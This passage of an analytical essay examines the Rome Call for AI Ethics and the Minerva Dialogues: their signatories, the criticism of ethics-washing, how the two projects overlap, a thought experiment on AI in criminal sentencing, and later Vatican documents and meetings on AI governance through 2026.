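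The best candidate for a change at IBM that resulted from signing the Call is the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and agencies that IBM co-founded in December 2023 to promote open-source AI. Darío Gil, then IBM's director of research, mentioned it in Hiroshima right after talking about "delivering on our commitments". But IBM Research traces the alliance to the company's existing belief in open development, and Meta is also a member although it has not signed the Call.

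The later companies spoke in much the same way. Robbins said the principles "align with Cisco's core belief" about trust, and Paglia himself referred to an existing corporate commitment. Amon said the Call "complements" Qualcomm's own Responsible AI Principles (RenAIssance Foundation's *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025)). Qualcomm's *Responsible AI* page links the company's work on technical standards and on certifying the origin of images to those principles, and lists the signing as a news item. For Salesforce, Niles spoke of "deepening" a commitment and mentioned Agentforce, the company's product for building AI agents. None of them named a product the company had changed, a contract it had turned down or an audit it had begun because of the Call.

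The Call has probably had little effect on products. Both the companies and the Foundation would benefit from publicising a good example, and they have had more than six years to find one. An engineer or lawyer inside one of these companies may still have won an argument by citing the Call without anyone outside knowing.

The Call's effects on meetings, teaching and vocabulary are easier to trace. The Notre Dame summit would not have happened without the Call, and its organisers planned a continuing network of universities. The new master's degree will be a concrete result if it goes ahead, although it comes from the Call's promoters rather than from a signatory that changed its practices. In June 2026, Religions for Peace's *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026) set out the six principles as a basis for discussion. The organisation's Japanese branch had helped to organise the Hiroshima event,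 so this is continued use by a partner rather than the Call spreading on its own.

The word "algorethics" has spread further. The RenAIssance Foundation reported that Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that governments must ensure the "practical application" of algorethics. The following month, the UN Secretary-General appointed Benanti to a 38-member advisory body on AI. His work on the Call may have helped him get the appointment, but he was already an established scholar of the subject.

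The Call has no rule on whether a ministry's signature binds the next cabinet. Italy has changed governments since 2020, but it still uses the Call's language, at least in Meloni's speech. When FAO (2021) marked the Call's first anniversary with the Academy, IBM and Microsoft, its announcement left Italy out of the list of first co-signatories.

### A cheap way to look good?

When the Call was launched, Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told Axios that "specificity is critical" for dealing with the harms AI could cause (*Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI*, 2020). Her institute wanted companies to open their technology to outside researchers and to protect whistleblowers. The Call requires neither, although anyone can check whether a company has done them. Axios also quoted the journalist Karen Hao, who had written about AI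 guidelines in general in 2019 and warned of "ethics-washing, where genuine action gets replaced by superficial promises".

The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) pointed out that the six values were already common in corporate programmes, including Microsoft's, and reported the suspicion that companies run such programmes to avoid regulation. This suspicion fits the Call less well than the charge of vagueness does, because the Call asks for new regulation and IBM publicly supported "targeted regulation" at the time. But the Call would not stop a company that supports regulation in principle from lobbying against a particular bill.

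The Foundation openly offers organisations that join a place in a network and "visibility" on the Call's website, and they promise to give the Call visibility in return. Cisco also got a papal audience on the day it signed. None of this shows bad faith, but signatories get immediate, certain publicity for making vague commitments that nobody outside can check.

The promoters reply that signing entails "a relevant engagement in terms of costs and industrial commitment", in the words of a statement that the RenAIssance Foundation publishes. No signatory appears to have put a figure on those costs, so the claim is hard to accept as it stands. Their better argument, in the same statement, is that the Call is a first attempt at a common ethical language and only the start of a series of initiatives. Ciucci went further in March 2026 and presented the Call as a method of dialogue between institutions,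 universities, religious communities and technology companies.

The Call has done well at bringing religions together. Few other documents on AI have signatures from the Church of England, a member of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, an Emirati sheikh and Japanese religious leaders. Its principles are broad enough to be easy to agree on, but the partners have kept meeting and signing new agreements for almost four years.

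The claim that this consensus prepares the ground for law is harder to assess. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, said in Hiroshima that the Call "embodies the spirit needed for global AI governance" and was in line with the UN's own efforts. Gill's job is to build such governance, but he did not point to any rule that had come out of the Call. A statute or treaty whose drafters cited the Call would be stronger evidence. Italy would be a natural place to look because it is the only signatory that can pass laws.

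## How far do the Dialogues and the Call overlap?

The Minerva Dialogues and the Rome Call have different organisers and mostly different people, and the Call seems to have grown out of the Academy for Life's own contacts with industry. Microsoft is the only company that has signed the Call and is also known to have had an executive at the Dialogues. The two overlap more in their ideas, although much of what they share was already common in AI ethics.

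### Organisers

Tighe credits the Dialogues with alerting the Vatican to AI, but he told Green that afterwards "different people were doing different things." He listed the Call among the work of other offices, describing it as "a very major initiative" that the Academy had taken on with IBM and Microsoft. His own office, then the Pontifical Council for Culture, discussed AI at its 2017 assembly as a question about human nature.

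The culture office also has a project in practical ethics. AI and Faith's *The Engagements of Silicon Valley with the Vatican* describes the Institute for Technology, Ethics and Culture, a partnership between the Dicastery for Culture and Education and an ethics centre at Santa Clara University in California. Business, academic and religious leaders meet there to assess the ethical problems of AI. This work resembles the RenAIssance Foundation's work for the Call, but each Vatican office has kept its own partners. Tighe saw some strength in the lack of cohesion, "because maybe we reach more places". The drawback is that a company can choose whichever forum is less demanding.

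### People and companies

Different people represent Microsoft in the two projects. Brad Smith, its president, signed the Call. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, has attended the Dialogues, and The Atlantic credits him with orchestrating the company's partnership with OpenAI. Reid Hoffman is another link, because he joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after the company bought LinkedIn.

IBM was one of the Call's first signatories, but no one from IBM appears as an attendee in public accounts of the Dialogues. Two former Google executives, Eric Schmidt and Carlo D'Asaro Biondo, have attended the Dialogues, but Google has not signed the Call.

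No public account places Benanti or Paglia at the Dialogues either. Benanti teaches at the Gregorian, one of Rome's pontifical universities. Tighe recalled that a few people connected with those universities came to the early meetings, so Benanti could have been one of them. AI and Faith attributes a description of the Dialogues to him, but the footnote cites Anne Bouverot's article. Because of the Chatham House rule, someone's absence from the public record is weak evidence that they didn't attend.

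Two looser links are institutional. Meghan Sullivan, who has attended the Dialogues, teaches at Notre Dame, which signed the Call in 2022. In 2025 she founded the DELTA network there to bring Christian principles into AI ethics, and The Atlantic reports that the network won a $50 million grant that December. Qualcomm, which signed the Call in 2025, belongs to the Human Technology Foundation, which Éric Salobir heads. Neither link is evidence that the Dialogues led anyone to sign the Call.

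Companies could also reach the Vatican without either project. In Crux's *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI* (2026), Brendan McGuire spoke of "small, one-on-one talks" with several companies over seven to nine years. He said executives from across the industry had also come to Rome for private conversations. McGuire says the Minerva talks that Tighe attended took place in California, but the other accounts put the Dialogues in Rome, so he may be using the name for a wider set of meetings.

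### Did the Dialogues lead to the Call?

The dates allow for a link, since the Dialogues began in 2016 and the first organisations signed the Call in 2020. The evidence that comes closest to showing one is an interview Benanti gave Tews in July 2025. Benanti said that American technology companies first made contact with the Vatican in 2016 and 2017, and that this led to a "gradual commitment" inside the institution. Francis became personally involved in 2019, when he met some technology leaders in a private audience. One of them showed Francis passages he had highlighted in a papal speech about young people and digital technology, and told him, "We are scared too. Let's do something together."

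Benanti called this kind of exchange the starting point of the Holy See's approach. He did not name the man with the speech or connect the group with the Dialogues.

Two known meetings in 2019 could fit the story. In February, Francis received Smith, together with Paglia. In September, he received the participants in "The Common Good in the Digital Age", the conference that Tighe called a fruit of the Dialogues. Lyman reported that executives from Facebook, Western Digital, Mozilla and Accenture had joined Hoffman there. Green spoke at the conference and met Francis when the pope addressed it.

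The February meeting is the better match. It was a private audience, while in September Francis gave a speech to a large group. The tone of Smith's reported words also fits. America Magazine quotes him telling Francis "We appreciate your voice" and calling it a critical moment. Benanti showed Microsoft's delegation round the Vatican Library on the same visit, so he could have heard the story first-hand. He spoke of "some tech leaders", and the delegation might explain the plural. But his memory for detail is imperfect, since he said in the same interview that 21 religions had signed in Hiroshima, where the organisers counted eleven religions and sixteen new signatories.

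The partnership behind the Call existed before the September conference, whether or not the man with the speech was a guest there. By February 2019, seven months earlier, Microsoft and the Academy had agreed to sponsor a prize together, and Smith had said he would come to the Academy's 2020 assembly, where he signed the Call.

Tighe's interview supports the same conclusion. When Green pressed him for specific results of the conversations with Silicon Valley, he named the 2019 conference and Salobir's work with companies, but not the Call, which he had described earlier in the interview. He may have omitted it out of tact, since it was another office's project, but a pledge signed by Microsoft and IBM would have been the obvious answer if he thought the Dialogues had led to it.

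Tighe and Benanti also disagree about how Francis came to the subject. Tighe credits European business leaders. Francis made his request to Tighe in about 2018, a year before the audience that Benanti considers the pope's first involvement. Each man probably best remembers the contact he was closest to.

AI and Faith also says the Call followed from the 2019 audience, but its source is Benanti's interview, so it adds no independent evidence. It also gives the wrong date for the Call, 2022.

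The Dialogues may still have helped indirectly. The Secretary of State had to approve the Call's text, and by then some Vatican officials had been discussing AI with people from Silicon Valley for more than three years. That could have made a pledge with technology companies seem less strange. Hoffman could also have told colleagues at Microsoft that the Vatican was worth talking to. Nobody involved has publicly said that either happened, whereas Benanti has described the route through Pier Luigi Dal Pino of Microsoft to himself and then to Paglia.

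### Two speeches by Pope Francis

Francis addressed both groups in early 2023. On 10 January he received the Call's signatories at a meeting that the Academy and the RenAIssance Foundation organised, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the meeting Rome Call for A.I. Ethics* (2023). In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (2023), he greeted Smith, Darío Gil of IBM and the FAO's chief economist by name but did not mention the Dialogues. He called the growing number of signatories "a significant step" and wanted algorethics to influence technical work as well as public debate.

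On 27 March he spoke to the Dialogues. Pope Francis (2023), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, said he was gratified by a consensus that AI development should respect six values. They match the Call's principles closely:

| Principle in the Rome Call | Value in the March address |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Inclusion | Inclusion |
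| Responsibility | Not in the list |
| Impartiality | Equity |
| Reliability | Reliability |
| Security and privacy | Security, and privacy as a separate value |

Francis left responsibility out of his list, but he had asked developers to act "ethically and responsibly" two sentences earlier. He did not name the Call, although he had praised it eleven weeks before.

The drafter of the March address may have had the Call in mind, but the list does not prove it, because most of these values were already common in AI guidelines. Inclusion and reliability were not among the values on which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found most agreement, so their appearance in the list is slightly stronger evidence of a link to the Call. But Microsoft's own programme had also included both.

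The rest of the address has more in common with Tighe's views. In his 2021 interview, Tighe said that inequality was a matter of access to power as well as wealth, and asked whether there was "even a sense of shared destiny". In March 2023, Francis said that digital technology had increased differences in wealth and in "access to political and social influence", and asked whether people could lose their "sense of having a shared destiny". Tighe had complained that consequentialism leaves out what cannot be measured, and Francis said that data alone cannot measure a person's value. Tighe or someone in his office very probably helped to write the speech, which would mean that ideas from the Dialogues' organisers reached a papal text.

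The March address was also the more demanding of the two. In January Francis encouraged people who had already signed the Call, and he criticized only discriminatory uses of AI. In March he asked whether national and international institutions could hold technology companies accountable for the effects of their products. He told the participants to make human dignity "the key criterion" for judging new technology, and he attacked the idea that the rich have simply earned their advantages. He also warned that agreement would be "no easy task", even though he welcomed a consensus. He probably meant that people agree on the names of the values but will find it harder to agree on rules.

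### A machine that passes sentence

Criminal sentencing brings out a difference between the two projects. Suppose a court wants to use an AI system that reads a defendant's file and sets the prison term. The Call's principles lead to questions about the quality of the system: whether it can explain why this defendant got six years and another got four, whether it treats people differently because of race or religion, whether it gives the same answer when the facts are the same, and whether it protects the private information in the file. The court would also have to use the system responsibly.

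These questions are useful, and many systems would fail them. But engineers could in theory build one that passes, and then none of the six principles would give the court a reason to refuse it. A critic could appeal to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the Call quotes, but would have to make the argument themselves.

At one of the Dialogues, Hoffman started from a similar position, thinking that AI might make better judges than people once the technical problems were solved. One of the Catholics present interrupted to ask whether people have "a right to be judged by humans". That objection concerns who has the authority to punish, so better engineering cannot answer it. A human judge can be held to account for a sentence and can decide to show mercy. If the right exists, it rules out even a machine that is fairer than any human judge.

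Tighe, the Dialogues' own organiser, has pointed to a drawback of this objection. He told Green that he understood why people say no to AI in decisions about parole or bail, given the risk of built-in bias, but that the present courts may be less effective than "even a semi-good AI system". He also warned against imagining human judges as better than they are. A right to a human judge does little for a defendant whose judge is prejudiced or careless. The Dialogues have no agreed position on sentencing, but they have raised the question of whether AI could do better than human judges, which the Call does not address.

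Francis came close to the participant's view in both speeches. He told the Call's signatories that it was "not acceptable" to entrust a decision about an asylum seeker's life and future to an algorithm. The Call itself contains no such ban. He told the Dialogues that nobody should use a person's past behaviour to deny them the chance to change. This would count against a system that lengthens a sentence because people with similar records tended to reoffend, even if its predictions were accurate. The principle would also restrict human judges, who take criminal records into account.

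### The two strands since 2025

In January 2025 the Dicastery for Culture and Education, which runs the Dialogues, and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. Word on Fire's *The Vatican's AI Ethics Trajectory* (2025) treats the note as the successor to the Rome Call and describes the Vatican as moving from "a broad declaration" to specific positions on labour rights and economic justice. The note is more specific than the Call, which doesn't cover lethal autonomous weapons or subsidiarity in the regulation of AI. According to Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the note warns against the first and applies the second. But a single trajectory implies more planning than the evidence supports, since the Call came from the Academy and the note came from two other offices.

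Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* followed in May 2026. Catholic Outlook stresses that it has greater authority because a pope issued it as part of the Church's social teaching. It also takes a wider view of who is answerable for AI. Leo wrote that technology takes on the characteristics of those who "devise, finance, regulate and use it", according to AI and Faith. The Call's responsibility principle covers only designers and deployers, so the encyclical adds investors and regulators. AI and Faith discusses the encyclical alongside both the Dialogues and the Call but quotes no passage in which Leo refers to either, and a citation would prove only that the drafters knew of them.

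The Vatican also set up its Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence that month. According to Catholic Culture's *Vatican AI commission holds 1st meeting*, members met for the first time on 17 June and agreed on two tasks. One is to coordinate the Holy See's departments and consider how they use AI, and the other is to be a point of reference for the many initiatives in the field. This is close to the coordination Tighe had hoped for in 2021. The commission gives the organisers of the Dialogues and the promoters of the Call an obvious place to work together, but neither task requires them to merge their projects.

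Members of the commission took part in a meeting on 30 October 2026 that the Academy organised with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. Leo told the participants that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that "institutions capable of putting these principles into practice" are missing, above all international ones (Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability mechanisms, so that people can challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy for harm (the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*, 2026).

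Leo does not mention the Call in either report, but his criticism fits it well. The Call supplied principles but no independent body to apply them, and the Dialogues do not supply one either. A closed meeting could hardly provide the scrutiny Leo described. The new commission coordinates Vatican offices and has no authority over companies.

Leo also returned to the problem in the sentencing example. He said that certain decisions "must never be delegated", and that those affecting life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". That would cover prison sentences, but oversight is a weaker requirement than a right to a human judge. A judge who reviews and approves a machine's recommendations might provide enough oversight, though that would depend largely on how often the judge disagreed with them.

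This partner was a change for the Academy, which had launched the Call with Microsoft and IBM. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that the Vatican could help steer AI onto a "pro-human path". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the leading developers were trying to build superhuman machines and must turn aside "before it is too late" (Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*). Renzo Pegoraro, the Academy's president, valued the meeting for bringing different perspectives into dialogue, and Tighe describes the purpose of the Minerva Dialogues in the same way. But the Academy's guests spoke on the record, and some want the industry to change course.
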